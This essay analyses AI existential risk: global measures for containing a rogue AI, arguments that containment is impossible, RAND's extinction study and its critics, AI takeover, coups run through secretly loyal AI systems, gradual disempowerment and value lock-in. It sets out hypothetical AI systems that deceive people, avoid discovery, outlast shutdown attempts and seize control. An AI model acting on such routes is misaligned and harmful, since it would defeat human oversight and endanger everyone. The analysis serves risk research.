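A nuclear explosion high above the Earth creates a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal walls could weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection.

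The pulses could do more harm than the problem they are meant to solve. They might wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while the AI recovered from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but no one can do it from a single place. The United States might have the most influence over the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But most of the directory would keep working for about a day from stored copies, and a capable AI system might not need it. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea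 cables, as well as satellites and private networks.

An internet shutdown would also leave the existing copies in place. It would slow their growth, but defenders would have to coordinate removal without the internet. In the growth model, suppose a shutdown cuts weekly growth from 20 per cent to 5 per cent and removal from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The weekly multiplier falls from 1.08 to 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008, so the number of copies still grows, though much more slowly.

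Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool. One would spread across computers and compete with the rogue system for processing power, and the other would find and delete it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but they remain highly speculative. The second tool might need so much independence that people could lose control of it as well. Its main advantage is that defenders could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to use whatever computing power it could find.

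None of this shows that people couldn't stop a rogue AI, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and any response that countries would have to coordinate from scratch. He thinks a local response would probably do less damage and carry less risk of retaliation than a global one if defenders know which buildings to target. He concludes that the existing global tools are unlikely to be reliable, so prevention is essential and governments should plan together before a crisis.

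The study also shows why anyone who judges a system "containable" should state how much harm containing it would cause. Suppose a government ends an AI attack with a hundred nuclear explosions that disable the electricity supply of several continents. The government has contained the AI system, but in doing so it may have caused a global catastrophe.

### The argument that containment is impossible

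Some computer scientists argue that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system, however good the defences. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base their argument on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can answer this correctly for every possible program and input. The argument then runs as follows:

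1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. Given any program and input, it always says correctly whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T where it can affect nothing and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T finishes and causes none if T runs forever. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes.
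4. The checker would then solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, the perfect checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a containment program must stop the AI system whenever it would cause harm, so the program must correctly determine in every case whether the system would do so. They conclude that no such program can work for every system, and a superintelligent system could in principle run any program.

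In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy makes the wider claim that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He bases this on impossibility results from several fields, and argues that anyone who disagrees should have to prove it. One of his examples is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally may stop in the middle of a motorway, while one that waits for somewhere safe has replaced part of the passenger's decision with its own. People therefore have less control over a system that relies more on its own judgement to keep them safe.

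The car example supports a claim about directing a system, which is different from containing it. A passenger who cannot specify exactly how the car should stop may still be able to cut the engine. Yampolskiy's demand for proof that people can control a system is reasonable when the system could kill everyone, but the lack of such a proof doesn't show that control is impossible.

The halting argument is valid, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a single checker that is right about all programs, but does not prevent engineers from verifying a particular program they built to be verifiable. For example, a program that counts to ten and stops will clearly finish. On a larger scale, the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved in 2009 that its code did what its specification required. They could do this because they kept the program small and designed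 it with the proof in mind.

A checker can be useful without being perfect. It could reject every program that it cannot prove safe, including many harmless ones, and the halting argument would not apply because the checker would not have to give a correct answer in every case. People also don't need to predict what a program will do before they cut its power. The argument would apply equally to ordinary software, since no checker can decide for every possible spreadsheet macro whether it will finish, yet people routinely contain badly behaved macros.

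But the reply is little reassurance about current AI systems. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, which nobody designed to be easy to verify. A proof would also need a precise definition of harm, which no one has, and would hold only if its assumptions about the hardware and the outside world were correct. Barrett and colleagues cite researchers who think that only provably safe AI would protect people from losing control, but this is not evidence that anyone can build such a system with the abilities of today's best models.

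The impossibility argument therefore does not establish whether people can stop a particular system, which depends on what the system can reach, how quickly people would notice a problem and what they would sacrifice to end it. Barrett and colleagues accept that there may be no effective way to control a highly advanced system, but suggest that modelling it would still be worthwhile because designers who discovered this in advance would know not to build it.

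## Judging whether humanity would survive and recover

An AI system that nobody can stop might still leave survivors. The fifth judgement therefore needs two arguments, one about whether anyone would survive and one about whether the survivors could rebuild.

### Why extinction needs its own argument

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live far apart, in different circumstances, and some could adapt. A long power failure might kill many people in a large city, while a family that herds goats and draws water from a well might lose little more than phone service. Even for a huge disaster, anyone who claims that it would end in extinction has to explain why attempts to intervene would fail and why nobody would survive through distance, luck or adaptation.

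A simple calculation shows how much dispersal can help. Suppose that survivors live in 1,000 isolated communities and that each has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 23,000, and on average ten communities survive. The calculation breaks down if the same thing can kill every community at once. Distance is good protection against bombs, which have to hit each place separately, and poor protection against a change in the climate of the whole planet.

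The definition of extinction also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki use the literal meaning, that no humans are left alive, so humanity would not yet be extinct if the only survivors were too old to have children. A forecasting tournament discussed in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) set the threshold at fewer than 5,000 people. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 820,000 people, 164 times that threshold. To get below 5,000, it would have to kill 99.99994 per cent.

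The same paper uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate the chance that an engineered pandemic, if one occurred, would cause extinction. The estimate is 0.2 per cent based on the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, and 3.9 per cent based on those of experts in the field. These estimates rest on judgement and differ by a factor of about twenty, but even the higher one implies that about 96 per cent of such pandemics would not cause extinction.

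### RAND's three cases

RAND looked for a complete route to human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They ignored any disaster that left survivors, and they asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

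The first case was nuclear war. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI system launched them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter (cooling caused by smoke blocking the sun). There are too few warheads to target everyone or to irradiate all usable farmland, and even deliberately burning the most flammable areas would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

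The team also doubted that AI could start such a war at present. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), they thought strict safeguards in nuclear command systems would prevent it, though this could change if governments gave AI models a part in launch decisions or if a model gained unauthorised access. This finding concerns how likely the war is, not how many people would survive it, so weaker safeguards would not overturn the case against extinction.

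In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Ladish puts the chance of extinction below 1 per cent even if the major powers used their entire arsenals. He thinks it could rise if countries deployed many more warheads or changed the warheads' design. An article from the Federation of American Scientists describes an older disagreement between the astronomer Carl Sagan, who believed nuclear winter could cause extinction, and the climate scientist Alan Robock, who considers it unlikely.

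Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that a *Lancet* study treats malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, although their likelihood is low. Anyone who takes that view of nuclear war still has to explain what would kill people in the southern hemisphere who live far from any likely target.

RAND's second case was pathogens. Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle to extinction is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and an AI would have to reach them too. The report is more hesitant than his article. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team say they couldn't determine whether this was a likely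 extinction risk, "but we cannot rule out the possibility".

The third case was malicious geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to do harm. Vermeer says that faster carbon dioxide emissions would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap much more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live.

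The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But the hypothesis was about AI, and they found it unclear what part an AI would play, so they did not call it false. The danger comes from the gases, which people could release without AI.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

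- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid discovery for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died.

The last requirement is easy to forget because most discussions of dangerous AI concern what it could do to people, not what it needs from them. The report says that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down. If an AI attacked before it could keep that infrastructure running without people, the shutdown would end the attack and leave survivors.

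People could supply some of what the system lacked, such as an objective. The Los Angeles Times notes that humans oversee the attack in RAND's pathogen scenario, so the AI could be obediently pursuing their objective. But they would have to be willing to die along with everyone else, and most terrorists and governments are not.

Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for an AI to cause human extinction, though "not completely out of the realm of possibility". He thinks somebody might build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger, and instead recommends reducing nuclear weapons, restricting the gases, monitoring more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research.

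His team acknowledged two points that make the separate verdicts less reassuring. An adversary could combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could die out later even if the attack left enough people to continue the species.

### If the AI gains control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that the RAND team gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to three methods, and that the team was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves.

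The Observatory's main objection is that those who seize power rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940. The Observatory calculates that killing about 0.01 per cent of the population was enough to gain control. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A comment below the post adds that such an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

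The figure of 0.01 per cent is too low because it leaves out those who died in the fighting before the bombing. But what happened afterwards supports the argument. During the occupation the Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, roughly 100,000 people, far more than the invasion had killed. The occupation ended because Allied armies outside the country were still free to fight. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no such armies, although it would first have to defeat or deceive every country, including those that had seen others fall.

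Another commenter complains that the Observatory has moved the goalposts, because RAND chose to limit its study to techniques that could cause extinction, and that the Observatory should have offered a technique of its own. This is a fair defence of RAND's choice of topic, but it doesn't support the general conclusion that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, because an AI might cause it by first gaining control. A concrete plan is also hard to provide. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its approach to safety, has said it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". That difficulty is only weak evidence against extinction, since a weaker chess player can't predict the moves that will beat him either, but it isn't evidence for extinction.

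RAND and the Observatory differ mainly on whether people could still resist during the killing. Most of the obstacles RAND identified depend on resistance, as the table shows.

| What keeps some people alive | While people can resist | After an AI has gained lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Communities can cut themselves off | The AI has time to find and reach them |
| Physical limits of weapons | A single war or pandemic leaves survivors | The harm no longer has to happen all at once |
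| Discovery | People who learn of the plan can act against it | People may know about the plan and be unable to act |
| The AI's need for human workers | Mass death shuts the AI down | The need still protects some people, until machines can do the work |

RAND's claim that none of its scenarios could happen by accident also depends partly on people being able to resist. People who noticed that the planet was becoming uninhabitable would normally try to stop it. If they had lost the power to do so, an AI's indifference might be enough to kill them. Humans have driven many species to extinction without intending to, by taking over their land.

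In the Observatory's argument, the last step to extinction is easier, but the AI must first gain and keep control of the world, and then either want people dead or not care whether they live. The Observatory doesn't show that an AI could gain and keep control. The latest book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, has the same gap. According to a Lawfare review, the questions it leaves open include whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

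RAND's study is therefore good evidence about attacks that people could still fight, such as the imagined pandemic that kills 400 million. It provides very little evidence about the imagined world where AI systems run everything and nobody can remove them. The number of survivors there would depend on what the systems did, deliberately or not. Under the broader definitions, such a world could be an existential catastrophe before anyone had died, so the dispute matters most to people who count only extinction as existential.

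### What survivors would need

If some people survive, the next question is whether they could rebuild. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* counts a drastic worldwide loss of political, economic or social complexity as well as a fall in population, so under this definition civilization could collapse while most people were still alive, at least at first.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery doesn't have to reproduce today's institutions or technologies. They ask whether people keep, or can restore, enough capacity for a viable human future. Five things seem most important:

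- **People.** A few thousand might save the species, but they couldn't run a steelworks and a medical school as well as growing their own food. Survivors also have to be close enough together to trade and marry.
- **Food.** A smaller population needs less, and stored grain buys time. But modern farmers rely on fertiliser, fuel and seed that they buy, and years of cold or drought could ruin harvests after the stores had run out.
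- **Knowledge.** Printed books can last for centuries without electricity, while digital records become unreadable once nobody can power or repair the machines. Practical skills disappear fastest if the people who had them die before teaching anyone.
- **Energy.** Earlier generations have already used much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. On the other hand, survivors would inherit dams, and large amounts of refined metal that their ancestors had to mine.
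- **Coordination.** Somebody has to share out food, settle disputes and persuade people to work on projects that may take decades to pay off.

A shortage of one resource can cause a shortage of another. Without fuel, each farmer can plough less land, so more people have to work in the fields and fewer are free to repair power stations.

Dependence on AI could weaken several of the capacities needed for recovery, even before a disaster. If the last engineers who could run a country's water system by hand have retired, a recovery that would otherwise take five years might take fifty.

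### How disagreement about recovery changes the label

Nobody has seen an industrial civilization collapse worldwide, so the evidence comes from smaller disasters. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and most European kingdoms, churches and towns carried on. This suggests that losing a large share of its people isn't enough to destroy a society. But most medieval Europeans were farmers who could feed themselves without a power grid, so the Black Death is weaker evidence about a society whose food supply depends on one.

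In a study on the EA Forum, Luisa Rodriguez distinguishes the chance that a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction from the chance that it would lead to indefinite technological stagnation or an inescapable dystopia. Survivors could avoid extinction and still face stagnation or dystopia, so a low estimate of extinction after a collapse does not mean that full recovery is likely.

Researchers disagree about the chance of recovery, and *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* describes how this affects their priorities. Some want to make collapse less likely or recovery more likely. Others think recovery is already so probable that money would do more good elsewhere, such as in preventing extinction or dystopia, even if collapse is a real possibility. The paper proposes modelling each type of recovery from each type of collapse separately. That seems better than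 a single estimate, since a pandemic that leaves every factory standing and a war that burns the cities would leave survivors with different problems.

Analysts who agree on the facts of a scenario can still categorize it differently if they disagree about the chance of recovery. Suppose an AI-designed pathogen kills 99 per cent of humanity and leaves 82 million people. Suppose also that a full recovery is worth 100 and a failure to recover is worth 0, the same as extinction. One analyst puts the chance of recovery at 95 per cent, so the expected loss is 5. Another puts it at 30 per cent, so the expected loss is 70. If an existential catastrophe means losing more than half of the future's expected value, the first analyst would call the pandemic a global catastrophe and the second would call it existential. Under the extinction-only definition in the U.S. Code, neither would call it existential.

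Analysts might also disagree because they mean different things by recovery. If the survivors built a peaceful farming society that lasted a million years but never developed industry again, an analyst whose standard was a viable human future might call that a recovery. Bostrom would class it as permanent stagnation, and therefore as existential. An estimate of the chance of recovery is hard to use unless the analyst specifies what level of society counts.

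Time matters as well, because survivors remain vulnerable while they rebuild. *Extinction of the human species* says that there were cataclysms in the distant past that might have wiped out humans if they had happened today, and a small population without industry would be less able to cope. Suppose survivors have a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each century until they recover. If recovery takes *c* centuries, their chance of lasting that long is

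$$P = 0.99^{c}$$

If survivors faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction each century, their chance of lasting until recovery would be 98 per cent if it took two centuries, 90 per cent if it took ten and 37 per cent if it took a hundred. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the real risk would probably fall as the population grew. Still, two analysts who agree that survivors could eventually rebuild may disagree about whether they would live long enough to do it.

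One recovery wouldn't guarantee humanity's future, because the recovered civilization could collapse again. That risk would be greater if the survivors rebuilt the technology that caused the first collapse and had forgotten why it was dangerous. Even with a 90 per cent chance of recovering from each collapse, a civilization would have less than an even chance of recovering from seven in a row.

### If the AI system is still running

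Most arguments for recovery assume that the disaster ends. Smoke falls out of the sky, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect. An AI system might still be operating when the survivors start to rebuild, and it could respond to what they do.

If people have stopped the AI system completely, the usual questions about food and energy apply. If they have only cut its power, copies may remain on stored computers, and survivors could restart the system when they restored the electricity. They might destroy old machines to prevent this, but they could then lose medical and engineering records that existed nowhere else.

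A hostile system that was still active could prevent recovery without killing anyone else. The survivors might have enough food, and enough engineers to repair the grid, and still fail because the system took control of the grid each time they got it working. They would have to communicate and organise without using anything the system could reach. A larger surviving population wouldn't necessarily help, because bigger projects are easier to notice.

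Survivors would have more bargaining power if the system needed them. A system that can't repair its own power supply has a reason to keep some people alive, and those people can refuse to work or sabotage the equipment. RAND's requirement that an AI be able to operate without human maintainers still matters after a collapse, because a system that meets it can ignore a strike.

The judgement about containment can therefore decide whether a collapse counts as existential. Suppose survivors have a 90 per cent chance of rebuilding if the AI has stopped, and a 10 per cent chance if it is still active and hostile. With a 60 per cent chance that it has stopped, their overall chance is

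$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

On the same scale as before, that is an expected loss of 42, below the 50 per cent threshold. If the chance that it has stopped is only 40 per cent, their chance of rebuilding falls to 42 per cent and the loss rises to 58, above the threshold. The death toll and the survivors' condition are the same in both cases.

An AI system that still works and follows instructions could help survivors by keeping technical knowledge available after the experts have died, and by teaching people to run water plants or make medicines. In the imagined pandemic, survivors might recover faster with such a system, provided they could check its advice and turn it off.

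Recovery becomes harder to judge if an AI system that nobody can direct does the rebuilding. It might restore farms and hospitals within twenty years, and the population might return to its old level within two centuries. An analyst who looked only at food, industry and population would say humanity had recovered, even though the survivors' descendants had no more power to change or remove the system than the survivors did.

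## Judging whether a loss of power would be permanent

People living under an AI system they can't remove may still have food, industry and many centuries ahead of them. Under the broader definitions, whether this is an existential catastrophe depends largely on the sixth judgement, which is whether humanity could ever regain its influence.

To call a loss of power irreversible, an analyst should list every realistic route back to human influence and explain why each would stay closed. Delegation alone doesn't meet this test, since a council that lets an AI system run its traffic lights can cancel the contract next year. Dependence doesn't meet it either, because people still decide who runs the electric grid even though a modern city can't go long without it. Even a very long duration isn't enough. The pharaohs' rule of Egypt lasted about three thousand years but ended when Rome annexed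 the country.

The table lists the main routes, most of which have ended or restrained governments in the past.

| Route back | Why it can work | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to work or pay taxes | Rulers need workers and taxpayers | Machines produce the wealth |
| Voting and lawmaking | Officials carry out the result | The result no longer changes what AI systems do |
| Disobedience by soldiers and police | Rulers need people to enforce orders | Machines enforce them |
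| Revolt | Crowds can outnumber or outlast the security forces | Surveillance finds the organisers early, and automated forces stop the rest |
| Help from outside | Other countries are still free and armed | The same order covers the whole world |
| Death or a change of heart among rulers | Successors may have other aims | The rulers don't die, or they can no longer change the system |
| Breakdown of the system | Its parts fail or fight each other | The system repairs itself, or its replacement also excludes people |

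Even if each of these seven routes had only a 5 per cent chance of success, people would have a 30 per cent chance of regaining influence through at least one of them, provided the chances were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because the surveillance that stops a revolt would also stop a conspiracy among officers.

The routes to regaining power may also close at different times. The loss becomes permanent only when the last one closes, which may be long after people have lost day-to-day control.

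### A sudden takeover by AI systems

If misaligned AI systems seized the world's weapons and communications within a week, elections would stop mattering and no free country would be left to send help. But until robots could mine copper and repair power stations, people could still go on strike, so the loss of power might become permanent only ten years later.

After that, people would have to hope that the systems changed their goals, fought each other or broke down. None of these would necessarily help. A system whose goals changed might be just as indifferent to humans as before. AI factions could overthrow one another for a million years, and people would regain influence only if one faction shared it or the fighting left all of them too weak to withhold it. Humanity could therefore be permanently excluded from power even if no particular AI system ruled permanently.

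### A small group that rules through AI

People could also use AI to seize power. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists four mechanisms that could lead to a totalitarian regime: AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone, systems that are openly loyal, better surveillance, and systems that faithfully follow bad values.

A president who orders the army to close parliament needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and some may refuse. If AI systems fly the drones and run the ministries, the president needs only the systems to obey. Secret loyalties are especially dangerous because the systems could appear neutral until the order came. The post describes a proposal from Forethought, a research organisation, to audit AI systems for such hidden objectives.

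Seizing power is easier than keeping it forever. Grey and Segerie count "a stable unremovable totalitarian regime" as an existential outcome, but a successful coup doesn't show that the new regime is stable or unremovable. If the regime controls only one country, outsiders can help its opponents. If it controls the world, its leaders may still quarrel, or die and leave power to someone with different aims. The leaders or their successors could also decide to give power back, but the chance of that depends on what they want.

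### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a coup or an AI rebellion, even if each AI system did what its owner asked. According to the paper, two things keep economies, states and cultures broadly in line with what people want. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that these institutions can't function without people, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. The paper argues that this dependence may matter more than deliberate action, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

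In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would the influence of the people who used to earn them. A company that kept humans in charge of every decision would risk losing to a rival that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, so fewer people could take those jobs back later.

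Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need to invest in education and the rule of law helped to move South Korea and Taiwan towards democracy, while states that rely on oil revenue can give less attention to their citizens. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would resemble an oil state. If it also automated its police and army, there would be no soldiers to refuse an order, and the government might detect a revolt before it began.

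Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an ideology however much it harmed humans.

Using one institution to correct another can make people more dependent on the one doing the correcting. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. People could then afford to buy things, but they would rely even more on a government that no longer depended on them and so had less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

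Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment leaves people more ways to regain power, since they may still own shares in AI companies and have the legal right to regulate them. But those rights help only if AI systems change what they do when voters or a court order it.

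Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect steady pressure in one direction, but less support for their claim that the result would be "effectively irreversible". They say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but the lack of a plan today doesn't show that every plan would fail. Their best evidence for permanence is the automation of the security forces, because it could prevent both disobedience and revolt. While people still staff the army and the power stations, it is too early to call the loss permanent.

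### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between sudden and slow causes. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some event triggers an "unrecoverable collapse".

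The accumulative process begins when AI systems cause local problems, such as disinformation or job losses. These problems spread through the links between economic, political and military systems and worsen one another, and society becomes less able to correct each new one. Eventually society is so fragile that a shock it could once have absorbed makes it collapse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process zigzags to allow for partial recoveries.

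Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

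In Kasirzadeh's scenario institutions fail, whereas in gradual disempowerment they may run very well without needing people. The collapse she describes is therefore permanent only if the survivors can't rebuild. She considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid disruption from COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to think that a collapse could spread everywhere, leaving no unaffected country to help. But most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, so it gives little reason to think that the collapse would last forever.

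The speed of the cause doesn't determine whether a loss of power is permanent. A sudden takeover might fail within a month, while a slow decline might become irreversible. Kasirzadeh illustrates the decisive view with Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". But a long decline could also include such a moment, when recovery becomes impossible.

### The lock-in argument

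Lock-in is a state of the world that, once reached, keeps itself in place indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a detailed case that it is possible in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Such systems, they argue, would make it feasible to keep an institution's values in force for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument has three premises:

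1. An institution can store its values without losing any information.
2. It can build AI systems that pursue those values faithfully and keep doing so.
3. If it already dominates the world's economy and armed forces, it can prevent anyone on Earth from ending its rule and can survive natural disasters.

The premise about storage is the strongest. Suppose that a computer keeps three copies of a rule and follows whichever version most of them agree on. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of an error at a given point, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about

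$$3 \times 0.001^2 = 0.000003$$

or three in a million. With five copies, the chance that most are wrong falls to about one in 100 million. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far apart, where a single fire or earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

People who share a text often disagree about what it requires, so an exact text would not be enough. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole artificial minds that understand what the founders intended. When a new problem arose, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it.

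They are less certain that AI systems would pursue the values faithfully, since nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably adopt chosen goals. A dominant institution would have an easier task than today's developers, because human-level systems would be enough and no competitor would force it to hurry. But even reliable systems might change as they learned about the world. The institution could reset them often, have less experienced copies supervise them, and put important decisions to a vote among many copies. A vote would cancel out random errors but wouldn't help if every copy had the same flaw. As a last resort, the institution could ban new philosophy and technology so that the systems encountered nothing unfamiliar. But if it did so too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

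The premise about defence covers both natural disasters and rebellion. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by blocking the sun and ruining harvests, which machines running on nuclear power don't need. To prevent rebellion, the institution could assign each person an AI system that watches them all the time. Finnveden and colleagues quote a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for chips that are probably at least as powerful as a human brain. At that price, watching 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output.

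They expect computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer. They also think less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. Their main doubt is about cyberattacks, because a single hack might do more damage in a highly centralised world.

This argument applies best to a small group with obedient AI systems. It assumes that an institution already dominates the world, so it doesn't show that anyone could reach that position. Finnveden and colleagues leave aside whether a world under misaligned AI would be stable, and gradual disempowerment may involve no single institution. They also claim only that lock-in is feasible and say little about how likely it is.

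Lock-in could even protect human influence, for example if an institution made free elections permanent and let voters decide everything else. The permanence test therefore depends on both how long an institution would last and what people could still change under it.

### Whether past tyrannies are a guide

Past tyrannies ended, including some whose leaders meant them to last forever, so a future one might end too. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the usual causes might no longer apply. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Dictators die and their successors change course, whereas AI systems don't age. The printing press helped spread Protestantism, but a society that had already invented every major technology would face no more such surprises. Soldiers have joined revolts or let them succeed, but loyal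 machines would not.

History is therefore weaker evidence about rulers who don't need people, but it still shows how many causes of failure they would have to prevent. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, because the other causes of failure would remain.

Even a small risk of falling will eventually end a regime if that risk never shrinks. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each century would almost certainly fall within 100,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to keep the risk to about one in 14,000 per century.

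Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could become more stable over time. If its chance of falling were 10 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. A young regime with obvious weaknesses may therefore be more likely to last forever than one that looks secure but has stopped improving its defences.

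### Competition and drift

Another objection is that competition would undo any stable order. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson describes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and suppress all deviation, or competition among many actors could settle on whichever values are most successful. So someone who doubts that a single ruler could hold the world forever might still expect competition to produce a lasting result.

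That result would include human influence only if relying on people were an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect the reverse, because companies and states that keep humans in charge would lose to those that don't. Competition is therefore a good reason to doubt that a dictatorship would be permanent, but a weak reason to doubt that human disempowerment would be.

Competition might also stop mattering once space is settled, a possibility MacAskill considers in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post on the EA Forum. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, its first owners could in principle keep it indefinitely. People who had no share at the start could then get one only through trade or a gift.

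### Whether there would be time to correct course

Gradual change seems to give people time to notice and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they treat society as passive, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand protection from AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds, so a trend towards disempowerment could branch or reverse.

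This is a strong objection to any forecast that the whole world will slide smoothly into disempowerment. It is a weaker objection to the claim that complete disempowerment would be permanent, because resistance has to succeed before machines can run both the economy and the police. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Differences between countries help only while the countries that keep people in charge can defend themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic competition to put such countries at a disadvantage. Neither paper estimates whether resistance would grow faster than automation.

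People may also fail to recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. Relative disempowerment could come with rapid economic growth and excellent public services. A regime that gradually became more stable, as Finnveden and colleagues describe, might have no distinct moment when its values became locked in. Kasirzadeh says researchers still don't know which early warning signs would show that a society was close to its threshold.

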